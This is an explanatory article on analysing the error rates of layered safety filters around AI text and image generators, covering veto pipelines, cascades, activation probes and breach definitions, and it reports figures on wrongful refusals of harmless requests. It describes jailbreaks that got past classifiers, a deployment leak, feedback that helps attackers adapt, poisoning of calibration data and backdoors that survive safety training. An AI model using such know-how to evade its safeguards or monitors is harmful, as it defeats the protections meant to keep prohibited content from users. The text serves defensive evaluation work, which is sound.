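# Security analysis of multi-stage generation pipelines with probabilistic safety filters

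## What a filtered generation pipeline is and why it is analysed whole

A filtered generation pipeline is a generative AI service in which separate safety filters surround the model that produces the text or images. Developers of chat assistants and image generators use these filters because the models can produce material that the developers prohibit, such as instructions for a chemical weapon or sexual images of real people, and training a model to refuse does not stop every such request. One or more filters examine the request, the model answers or declines, and further filters examine the answer before it reaches the user. Each stage has some error rate. Security analysts want to know how often prohibited content reaches the user, how often harmless requests go unanswered, and how reliable both figures are.

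A *safety filter* is a component that scores a request, a partial output or a finished output and then passes it, blocks it or escalates it to another component. A *stage* is any step that can stop or change a request or an output. Filters are stages, and so is the model's own refusal.

### Two requests, followed from end to end

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built to keep weapons information from users. Suppose a user asks a chat assistant with this pipeline which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The question first reaches an input classifier, a language model retrained to detect requests that seek restricted material or try to get round the filter on the answers. This question is harmless, so it passes to the guarded model, which writes the answers. The guarded model is also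 trained to refuse some requests, but it starts to answer this one. As the answer appears, an output classifier scores it after every token (the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step). The score estimates, from the part written so far, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a set threshold, the service cuts the answer off, but it can't take back what the user has already read.

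An image service cannot work quite like this, since a half-drawn picture is of little use to anyone, and its checks sit before and after the drawing. Take a user who uploads a holiday photograph and asks for a different background. In the service that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers, a language model checks the request against policy before anything reaches the image generator, and can refuse it there. Next a monitor, a second model that OpenAI trained to reason about images and intentions, examines the text and the photograph together and can block generation. Then the generator draws. The same monitor examines the finished picture, and only after that does the user see it. (The list on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now includes a card for a successor, Images 2.6.)

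### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

None of these filters applies a rule that settles every case. A filter computes a score s(x) for an item x and blocks the item when the score reaches a threshold t. Prohibited and harmless items overlap in their scores. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about a lethal dose in exactly the same words, and a streaming filter has to judge a sentence that nobody has finished writing. Wherever the operator sets t, some items land on the wrong side of it. Two rates describe the errors:

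- miss rate = P(s(x) < t, given that x is prohibited), the share of prohibited items that the stage lets through;
- false-positive rate = P(s(x) ≥ t, given that x is harmless), the share of harmless items that the filter flags.

Raising t lets more prohibited items through but flags fewer harmless ones. The miss rate and false-positive rate at the chosen threshold together form the filter's *operating point*. A single accuracy figure therefore cannot adequately describe a filter, and a miss rate is of little use without the false-positive rate, because a filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

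A streaming filter stops the answer if the score at any token is too high, so the answer's overall score is its highest score at any token, and a longer answer gives the filter more chances to fire by mistake. Sharma and colleagues found that training the output classifier on the running maximum of these scores improved its performance. The guarded model has no threshold for an operator to adjust, but it can also miss, by complying with a prohibited request, or produce the equivalent of a false positive, by refusing a harmless one.

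A developer sets the threshold according to how much harm a miss could do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model that the company considered capable of serious damage in areas such as cybersecurity. The announcement says the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not a false-positive rate, because it counts sessions rather than requests and includes correct flags as well as wrong ones. Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its coding tool would see around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, but this is partly because Anthropic now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities. A count of flags alone cannot show whether a filter has become more accurate or its owner has shortened the list of things to flag.

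### Vetoes and cascades

A *breach* occurs when prohibited content passes through the whole pipeline and reaches the user. A miss at one stage is not a breach if a later stage catches the item. In a *veto pipeline*, any stage can block an item, so a breach occurs only if every stage misses it. Both services above are veto pipelines.

Harmless requests also have to pass every stage of the pipeline. The *false-refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that the whole pipeline fails to answer, therefore tends to grow with each stage that can refuse. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports measurements of this effect for an earlier image generator. OpenAI took thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get prohibited pictures, turned them into an automated test, and ran it twice. With prompt blocking and output blocking alone, the system produced unsafe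 output in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused in 5.9%. Adding the chat model's own refusals reduced unsafe output by about a third, to 2.9%, but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%. Ordinary users would probably meet fewer wrongful refusals than this, because the test conversations came from people trying to break the system.

In an *escalation cascade*, a filter that uses little compute selects which items a stronger filter examines. Developers use cascades because running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute; the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested added 23.7% to the compute used for each answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a cascade for cybersecurity. A probe, a small detector that works on the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and escalates whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model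 then examines the escalated conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block.

Errors in a cascade combine in nearly the opposite way to errors in a veto pipeline. The stronger second filter never checks what the first filter passes, so any harmful item the first filter misses gets through the cascade. A harmless item, however, is blocked only if both filters flag it. Real services nest the two arrangements, and a cascade can serve as one stage in a veto pipeline. An analyst who treats the cascade's two filters as independent vetoes will get the wrong answer.

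### Where the idea of layers comes from

The case for a veto pipeline rests on the "Swiss cheese" model, which Sharma and colleagues take from 1990 work by James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. In this model each defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) treats the model as another name for defence in depth, which it traces to cybersecurity, and applies it to the usual trio of input filter, refusal training and output filter. The model assumes that the holes are in different places, since three slices with holes in the same spot stop no more than one. The stages of a pipeline therefore have to fail on different items, and buying or training three filters doesn't guarantee that. The image service above uses one monitor for both its input check and its output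 check, though its blind spots need not coincide because it checks a prompt first and then a picture. The number of layers doesn't show whether two stages miss the same items, so this has to be measured.

### Why the system is the unit

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it describes as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". The system card confirms that the two share identical weights, the numbers produced by training that determine what a model can do. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, is available only to organisations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted.

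On most interfaces, when the cascade flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The filters fired consistently across all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does on such tasks, while Mythos 5.1 performs better than any model the company had released before. Anthropic notes that interventions by the safeguards probably also lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, an ordinary programming benchmark, where it scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. How dangerous "the model" is therefore depends on its configuration.

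Parts of the configuration other than the filters also affect safety. Anthropic tested the shared model without its production filters on requests that violate the company's usage policy. Through the programming interface, with no instructions from the operator, 94.67% of responses were harmless. On the claude.ai website, where a standing set of instructions precedes every conversation, 99.53% were harmless. The share of bad responses was about eleven times lower on the website (0.47% compared with 5.33%), although the weights were the same and neither test used filters. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. Anthropic deliberately graded harshly, counting some answers that discouraged drug use as failures because of the detail in them, so the gap between the two results is more informative than their absolute level. The gap is large enough that a miss rate measured on the bare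 model would be a very poor estimate for the website.

The older chat pipeline also shows why filters should be analysed together with the rest of the system. In automated tests that included novel attempts to get round its restrictions, Sharma and colleagues found that a Claude model refused 14% of the attempts by itself and over 95% with classifiers around it, while refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. In their trial with human attackers, one participant seemed to have beaten the defence completely, until the team discovered that a deployment error let up to 128 further tokens reach users after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier had worked, so testing it alone would not have revealed the leak.

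### What the analyst has to produce

The leak shows why the analysis starts with a map of every stage, what each one receives, what happens to an item it flags, and any fallback model that answers instead. The map lists rerouting separately because a harmless request answered by a weaker model does not count as a false refusal, even though the user gets a worse answer. The analysis also needs a threat model, which states what content is prohibited, who is trying to obtain it and what they can do. Miss rates can't be interpreted without a threat model, because a filter that catches careless requests may do much worse against people who study it. McKenzie and colleagues accordingly advise developers to test the layers as one system, against adversaries who understand its structure.

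The analyst should then report error rates for each stage and separately for the assembled pipeline, since neither set replaces the other. OpenAI tested two versions of its Images 2.5 model with prompts it wrote to produce prohibited images, and reports that 1.09% ended with an unsafe image on the user's screen for one version and 1.41% for the other. This is a *residual breach rate*, the share of prohibited attempts that succeed against the assembled pipeline, and it is the number that matters most to the public. But OpenAI's table puts everything the safety stack blocked into one column, so a reader cannot tell which check stopped which attempts, or what would happen if one check broke. Finally, the analyst should state the residual risk, meaning how many breaches to expect, how uncertain that estimate is, and under which conditions it holds. OpenAI states such conditions for its own figures,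 which apply to a fixed set of hard prompts and do not represent ordinary traffic.

### A worked example

Published figures rarely cover every stage of one service, so the calculations in later sections use an invented one. Its numbers come from no real system. The service receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are prohibited, and it is a veto pipeline with three stages. Its operators have measured each stage separately:

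| Stage | Prohibited items it lets through | Harmless items it wrongly stops |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 20% | 0.5% |
| Model's own refusal | 30% | 1% |
| Output filter | 10% | 0.3% |

In the first row, the input filter stops 80 of the 100 prohibited requests each day. It also stops 0.5% of the other 999,900, or about 5,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one in sixty of its blocks is correct. Prohibited requests are so rare that even this low false-positive rate accounts for most of the filter's blocks.

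The remaining 20 requests go on to the model. Multiplying 20 by 30% and then by 10% is valid only if a request that gets past one stage is no more likely than any other prohibited request to get past the next.

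## Mapping the pipeline and choosing where the filters sit

Two stages are likely to miss the same request if neither receives the part that makes it harmful. The analyst therefore needs to know what each stage receives before estimating how often they fail together. A diagram with boxes for "input filter", "model" and "output filter" doesn't show this, so the map has to record it for every stage.

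### What to record

The analyst follows one request through the service, from the user's message to the user's screen, and stops at every component that can block or alter something. For each one the record states:

- what the stage sees, in the exact form in which it arrives;
- what it cannot see;
- what it changes;
- which verdicts it can give;
- what the service does after each verdict;
- what the service does if no verdict arrives in time.

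The exact form of a filter's input matters because the filter often checks a substitute for the content. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI runs safety models on the prompts, on frames from the finished video, on transcripts of the audio and on written descriptions of the scenes. A transcript leaves out tone of voice, and a single frame doesn't show movement. Someone who reads only "sees the video" in the record would miss both gaps.

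A stage's input can also include conversation history and account history. In manual tests of the ChatGPT web interface, DeVilling (2026) documented in *The Violation State* a safety state that persists through a conversation if it begins with an uploaded copyrighted image. A test that sends every request in a new conversation would miss such an effect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, so two users can send the same request and get different results.

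The analyst should check the entries against the running service, especially those describing what happens after a filter's verdict, where Sharma and colleagues found their leak. One way is to have the operator set a filter to flag a harmless phrase, then send that phrase and see what reaches the screen.

A service with several interfaces needs a map for each. OpenAI's Astra model needs at least three, because its monitoring varies with the interface and the type of request. The monitor examines an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it is acting outside the user's instructions. It doesn't cover Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for programmers. In the Responses API, another of these interfaces, it examines requests that carry no lasting conversation identifier, but it can't join them into one history or pause the conversation automatically.

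### A text service

The invented service with three stages might have the following map.

| Stage | Sees | Cannot see | Changes | Verdicts, and what follows | If it times out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Latest message | Earlier messages, the answer | Nothing | Pass: message goes to the model. Block: user gets a fixed notice | Message goes to the model |
| Model | Whole conversation, operator's instructions | Scores from the filters | Writes the answer | Comply or refuse: either text goes to the output filter | User gets an error notice |
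| Output filter | Answer so far | The request, the rest of the answer | Nothing | Pass: user gets the next words. Block: answer stops, earlier words stay on screen | Answer stops |

The table shows three problems that the error rates in the previous section don't reveal. No filter has access to both the request and the answer; only the model does, and it is the component an attacker is trying to manipulate. The input filter also doesn't have access to earlier messages, so its 20% miss rate probably holds only for requests that fit into one message. Finally, the two filters behave in opposite ways when they are late, and the operators may not have chosen this deliberately.

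### An image service that rewrites prompts

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the image generator that the company added to ChatGPT that year. In a service built this way, the chat model can rewrite the user's request before the generator receives it, usually to add detail. The next map, also invented, takes the order of its checks from OpenAI's Images 2.5 but adds a rewriter and puts a separate image classifier at the end.

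| Stage | Sees | Cannot see | Changes | Verdicts, and what follows | If it times out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check | User's words | Rewritten prompt, picture | Nothing | Pass: request goes to the rewriter. Refuse: user gets an explanation | User gets an error notice |
| Rewriter | User's words | Uploaded photographs, picture | The whole prompt | None | User's own words go on |
| Input monitor | Rewritten prompt, uploaded photographs | User's own words, picture | Nothing | Pass: both go to the generator. Block: no picture | No picture |
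| Generator | Rewritten prompt, uploaded photographs | User's own words | Makes the picture | None | User gets an error notice |
| Image classifier | Finished picture | Both versions of the prompt | Nothing | Pass: user sees the picture. Block: user gets a notice | Service withholds the picture |

The rewriter never blocks anything, but it counts as a stage because it changes what every later stage receives. If a user asks for a battle scene and the rewriter adds wounds and blood, the input monitor may block a harmless request because of words the user never wrote. A rewriter can also drop the detail that made a request prohibited. Sometimes the resulting picture is harmless too, and sometimes it is still prohibited but the monitor can no longer detect this from the prompt. The monitor's error rates therefore have to be measured on rewritten prompts. Rates measured on users' own words would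 apply only when the rewriter times out.

The image classifier has a gap similar to the one in the text service's output filter. A picture of a man in a hospital bed may be acceptable or a prohibited fake, depending on whether the user asked for a particular person, and the classifier has no access to the user's request.

The map also shows which results depend on the filters. In OpenAI's tests of Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models, the residual breach rate was 0.52% for sexual images and 0.35% for political ones. The safety checks blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, and 10.4% ended in a safe picture. The checks blocked only 9.2% of the political prompts, and 90.4% ended in a safe picture. If the checks stopped working, the service would probably produce far more prohibited sexual images than political ones.

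In OpenAI's category for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the checks blocked 10.2% of prompts, and another 2.86% led to unsafe pictures being shown to the user. So among prompts that did not end in a safe picture, more than a fifth got past the checks, compared with about one in 170 for sexual images. OpenAI warns that sample sizes vary between categories, so these ratios are rough.

### Before, during or after generation

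Blocking a request before generation saves all the compute needed to produce an answer, but the filter has to predict an answer that doesn't exist yet. A question about how a virus enters a cell may lead to a textbook paragraph or to a laboratory protocol. OpenAI gave a similar reason for changing how it trains its models from GPT-5 onwards. A request in biology or cybersecurity can often have a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one, so the training now focuses on whether the output is safe instead of sorting users' intentions into two classes. OpenAI reports that this improved safety, especially on requests with both good and bad uses. An input filter can't check the output, so a threshold strict enough to stop the protocol will often stop the textbook paragraph too.

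A filter that runs during generation can stop an answer partway. The filter may be a separate classifier that scores the text every few tokens, or a probe that reads the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces each token. A probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway, but it works only with the model it was trained on. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, so an analyst should treat a model update as a change of filter as well.

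Users can still read the start of a harmful answer before such a filter fires. OpenAI partly addresses this with a method it introduced for the models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and kept for Astra. When an activation classifier signals that harmful content may be about to appear, the service pauses the text while a separate check examines it, then blocks the answer or resumes. A false alarm only makes the user wait briefly, so OpenAI can set the classifier to fire more readily than a filter that ends the answer.

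A filter that runs on the finished answer has the most information, but it adds a delay. The delay matters little for pictures, but for text it means the operator can't show words as the model writes them.

An operator can avoid the delay by running the check alongside the service, as OpenAI does with its monitor for agents. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can then occur before the monitor intervenes. The map should mark such a monitor separately from the stages that can hold an item back, because it may act too late to prevent a breach, though it can limit the damage.

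### Why separate input and output filters left gaps

Anthropic's researchers moved their filters after attacking their own earlier design, as described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), the successor to the work by Sharma and colleagues. Testers found prohibited exchanges that got past both the input and output classifiers because neither could detect the harm from its own side alone.

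Suppose a filter reads only the answer to a cooking question: "Warm it slowly and stop when it thickens." This is good advice about custard, but the filter cannot determine what "it" refers to. Making the question filter and the answer filter each more accurate on the text it reads doesn't fix this, because the missing information is in the other text.

Two attacks that got past the filters also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that degrade the model less.

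To address this, the researchers replaced the input classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which first scores the request by itself. As the model writes, the classifier scores the answer in batches of tokens, together with the request. The service stores the computation on the request so that the classifier doesn't repeat it for each batch. The researchers found that requests the input filter had scored as harmless often became recognisable as harmful once the model started to answer.

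Their input classifier, adapted from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, worked well in the new role without any change. The new setup used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, because a model of Haiku's size now read every answer in place of the smaller output classifier.

The exchange classifier closes the gap in the map's "cannot see" column, except for the part of the answer that the model hasn't written yet. But it replaces two filters with one, so if that filter misses something, only the model's own refusal can stop it. Cunningham and colleagues note that an operator could keep the output classifier as well, but they tested the exchange classifier without it.

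### Making it affordable with a cascade

The researchers next put an exchange classifier that used less compute in front of the accurate one. It was about a third of the size of the second classifier, which they adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests. They could accept many false alarms because a flag only sent the exchange to the second classifier.

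About 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first uses about 0.33 on every exchange and the second adds an average of 0.1, so the first accounts for about 77% of the total. Reducing the second classifier's compute would therefore save little. The full system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but the newer second-stage model gave a threefold reduction by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade and the other changes.

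### The probe and the problem of a harmless beginning

The first stage used most of the computation, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. At each token t, the probe multiplies each of the guarded model's activations by a learned weight and adds the results to a constant to get a score z(t). A standard function then turns the score into a probability of harm. The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

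A probe trained in the most obvious way performed worst, for two reasons. One is that activations are noisy, and a single odd token could end a harmless answer. The researchers therefore averaged the score over the last M = 16 tokens during training:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)] / M

Averaging the token scores mostly removes an isolated spike, but a harmful passage still raises the average because it raises the score for many tokens in a row. In deployment, the service keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it then has to store only one number.

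The other reason is that the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two answers start with the same harmless paragraph about the history of chemistry, but only one goes on to give prohibited instructions. The training data then labels the paragraph harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. An ordinary training loss weights the error at every token equally, and it is lowest when the probe gives this paragraph a 50% chance of harm. That score is wrong for a filter that must let the paragraph through and stop the instructions that follow.

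The researchers instead weighted the error at each token by

w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ),

where the sum runs over all scored positions s, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate (they used τ = 1). If an answer had only three scored positions, with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3, the last would receive 99.8% of the weight. In a harmful answer, this lets the probe give the opening a low score at almost no cost, provided that it gives the harmful part a high one. In a harmless answer, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the worst false alarm. This fits the way the service uses the probe, since one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

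The researchers tested averaging and weighting on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were not in the training data. Each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most. The best probe used activations from every layer of the model and let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than the cascade's lightweight classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

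Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to a lower correlation. When they ranked the attacks by each filter's score, the rankings of the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than those of the two separate classifiers. The probe was trained on much the same data, so the difference probably arises because it reads the guarded model's internal state.

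This evidence is useful for choosing filters that examine different things, but it does not measure co-failure. Two filters can rank most attacks differently and still miss the same few at their thresholds. The researchers also chose the weights for each average on the same data they used to report the results, which tends to inflate the averages' reported performance, though equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

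In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates those above a threshold to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then decides on escalated exchanges using 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic. At that rate, it would escalate about 55,000 of the hypothetical service's million daily requests.

### How the four designs compared

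To compare the designs, Anthropic paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, meaning attack strategies that get past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if language model graders found that it drew out answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

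| Design | Model it guarded | Compute, relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
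| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The compute column is the most convincing part of the table. The 3.5% is a share of the compute the old filters used, not of the compute the guarded model uses. Refusals fell at first but then rose, and the final system refused more real traffic than the two designs before it, so its compute savings may have meant more refusals for ordinary users. Anthropic measured the final system's 0.050% refusal rate over December 2025 by running the filters on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting them block anything.

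The vulnerability rates are harder to interpret because they rest on very few events. If the exchange classifier were as easy to beat as the old pair, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about one time in four. For the final system, the figure is about one in seven. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in 22 if they were as easy to beat as the old pair. Reading the request and answer together therefore probably helps, but we can't tell from the table which of the three newer designs is safest.

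The tests also used three different models behind the four sets of filters. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this hardly affects the comparison of the first two designs, because their earlier work found that the classifiers mattered most for the whole system's robustness. They also changed the questions and the payments for the cascade test. All the authors work at Anthropic, which built the systems, ran the programme and decided what counted as a success.

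Testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage cascade that answered every question in detail either, but a footnote reports that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The number of vulnerabilities found depends on the testers, and a more capable group could find more.

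### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first tier has an easier task. For Astra, a fast classifier decides whether a conversation relates to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. OpenAI runs more than one such classifier, including some that use the model's activations, and escalates the content if any of them flags it. The second tier is a safety reasoner, a language model that OpenAI trained to apply its policy. It identifies the response's risk category, if any, and blocks responses in the high-risk categories.

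A topic filter doesn't have to distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker, so it can be simple and still miss little. But it sends all requests from vaccine researchers to the second tier, which could become expensive on a service with many biologists. Anthropic's probe for weapons information tries to make this harder distinction from the start, and escalates less if it succeeds. The choice seems to depend more on the field than on the company, since Anthropic's cybersecurity cascade for Claude Fable 5.1 also begins with a topic screen.

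Since the second tier can't correct the first tier's misses, the most important number for either cascade is the first tier's recall, the share of prohibited items that it escalates. OpenAI evaluates the Astra monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples, but reports only the combined performance of the two tiers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives an early recall of 93.5% for the safeguards as a whole, measured on key prompts from testers who attempted six tasks related to new biological threats. This figure doesn't show which tier missed the other 6.5%. If those prompts never reached the safety reasoner, OpenAI would have to improve the topic classifiers, because a better reasoner would not catch any of them. If the reasoner examined the prompts and passed them, OpenAI would have to improve the reasoner instead.

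## Defining the breach and the adversary

OpenAI reports a recall of 93.5% for GPT-5.6, but the same safeguards could have produced a different figure if the testers had attempted other tasks or been more patient. The analyst therefore has to specify what counts as a breach and who is trying to cause one before measuring anything.

### From a usage policy to a testable definition

An operator usually starts from a usage policy, a list of things that users may not do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends turning each rule in the policy into a requirement on the safeguards. For example, a rule against using the model for malicious cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent that use. The developer then states which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. Two testers could still disagree about whether a particular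 answer violates the requirement.

Researchers often use attack success rates to compare the safety of AI systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such a rate has a clear meaning only when the testers have specified the criterion for success, the range of goals the attackers pursue, the conditions they work under, and the rule for combining many attempts into one figure.

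For one category of content in the invented text service, a definition might read:

A breach occurs when a person without vetted access receives text that gives at least half the steps in the operator's reference answer for making a chemical on its prohibited list. Text counts from the moment it appears on the screen, even if the service then stops or deletes the answer. Testers treat each chemical as one target and count results per target.

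The definition refers to a list because a theme such as "dangerous chemistry" would leave too much to each tester's judgment. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 prompts meant to violate providers' usage policies. Some of the prompts on adult content only asked for things like tips on dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activity, they judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were harmless. The study that introduced the set reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in many of these cases the model may only have answered a reasonable question.

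The requirement of half the steps sets how detailed an answer must be to count as a breach. Without it, a tester could count encyclopaedia-level information, such as why a chemical is toxic, as a failure of the service. The definition also excludes people with vetted access, because an operator may deliberately give them more access than other users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1.

The sentence about text on the screen determines how to treat partial answers. A test that ignored every answer the filter flagged would have missed the leak that Sharma and colleagues found.

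### How the counting rule changes the rate

Suppose four testers attack the service. Each tester gets five targets and makes 50 attempts at each, for a total of 1,000 attempts on 20 targets. Twelve attempts succeed across four targets, and three of the testers have at least one success.

| What the operator counts | Successes | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Targets reached at least once | 4 of 20 | 20% |
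| Campaigns that reached at least one target | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Campaigns that reached all five targets | 0 of 4 | 0% |

All four rates are correct, so the operator has to choose the one that matches the harm. If every prohibited picture hurts the person it shows, each successful attempt matters, so the first row is the right one. A recipe is harmful once someone has it, however many attempts failed first, so the rate per target is more informative. The last row would suit a project that needs all of its parts. The residual breach rate counts attempts, so publishing only that figure for recipes would make the service look much safer than it is.

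Researchers have compared attack success rates counted in different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method drew 392 responses for each target and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the second had a single response judged. If each response independently has a 1% chance of success on some target, the probability that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show which method is better.

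A success rate per attempt can't be converted into a rate per target afterwards. An average of 1% could mean that one attempt in a hundred succeeds for every target, or that every attempt succeeds for one target in a hundred and none succeed for the rest. In the second case, 392 attempts at each target would still succeed for only 1% of targets. The operator should therefore log the target of each attempt.

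### What the adversary wants and can do

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers on generative AI by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most filters address misuse, where the attacker wants content the operator prohibits. An attacker may instead want to stop other people from using the service, or to learn private information about them. Filters can make both goals easier to achieve, as the next section explains. Each goal needs its own definition of a breach, because a filter that blocks everything prevents all misuse but also stops people from using the service.

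Besides the number of attempts, the number of accounts matters because some defences apply to individual accounts. OpenAI restricts Astra's cybersecurity answers for accounts it considers higher risk, which does little against someone who opens a new account after each warning.

Feedback is whatever the attacker learns from a failed attempt. In the invented text service, a notice in place of an answer suggests that the input filter blocked the attempt, and an answer that breaks off suggests that the output filter did, even though neither filter reveals its score. This feedback helps an *adaptive adversary*, an attacker who adjusts attempts to the defence. Knowledge of the filters also helps, and it can range from none to a complete copy of a filter that the attacker can study offline.

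The attacker may also influence parts of the service other than the request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks made while a model is learning from those made while it is in use. In a filtered pipeline, influence during use could mean control over a web page or document that the service retrieves. Influence during learning could mean control over a model update or over the calibration data, the labelled examples from which an operator sets a filter's threshold. For example, an operator might set the threshold so that the filter flags 0.5% of the examples labelled harmless. If an attacker gets enough high-scoring prohibited items into the data with that label, the threshold will rise and the filter will miss more prohibited items.

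Three profiles cover much of this range:

| | Casual user | Persistent outsider | Supplier inside the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prohibited content, often out of curiosity | Prohibited content, disruption or information about others | Any of these, possibly for many users at once |
| Attempts and accounts | A few, from one account | Thousands, from many accounts | Possibly none |
| Feedback | An answer or a notice | Patterns across many answers and notices | Scores, logs or private tests of its own component |
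| Knowledge of the filters | Almost none | Published documents and guesses from earlier attempts | Full knowledge of its own component |
| Influence | Own messages | Own messages, some retrieved documents | Model updates, training data or calibration data |
| Useful evidence | Tests with a fixed set of prompts | Tests with attackers who adapt | Checks on each update and its source |

The last row matters when an operator quotes a safety figure. OpenAI's residual breach rates for Images 2.5 come from a fixed set of hard prompts, so they are more informative about determined users who don't adapt than about someone who studies the service for a month. Testing against either kind of user doesn't cover a supplier, who may deliver a component that behaves well until it receives a particular input. NIST cites research in which hidden behaviour planted in a pre-trained model survived later safety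 training, so an operator can't rely on its own training to remove such behaviour. NIST mentions designing applications as if the model were untrusted, which limits the damage its outputs can do.

The second and third profiles can overlap. According to NIST, attackers sent millions of emails around 2016 to try to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. They had no position inside Google, but the filter learned from the mail it received. A pipeline that retrains its filters on user traffic gives every persistent outsider some of the influence a supplier has, and the analyst should mark this on the map.

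### Harmless users

Most failures in the invented service don't involve an attacker. If no two of its three stages ever stopped the same harmless request, together they would turn away about 18,000 harmless requests each day, compared with 100 prohibited requests of any kind.

Villa and colleagues treat this side of the analysis as a separate property, *completeness*, meaning that the system behaves as intended when nobody is attacking it. They define security as good behaviour against an adversary with stated capabilities. A system has to satisfy both. The distinction is useful because the two need different test data. An operator should measure false refusals on ordinary requests, not on failed attacks that happen to be harmless.

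The description of harmless users should be as specific as the adversary profiles. A false refusal rate for all users together can hide a much higher rate for toxicologists or crime novelists, whose ordinary questions resemble prohibited ones. The operator should name these groups before the test and report their rates separately.

### Harm that no single request shows

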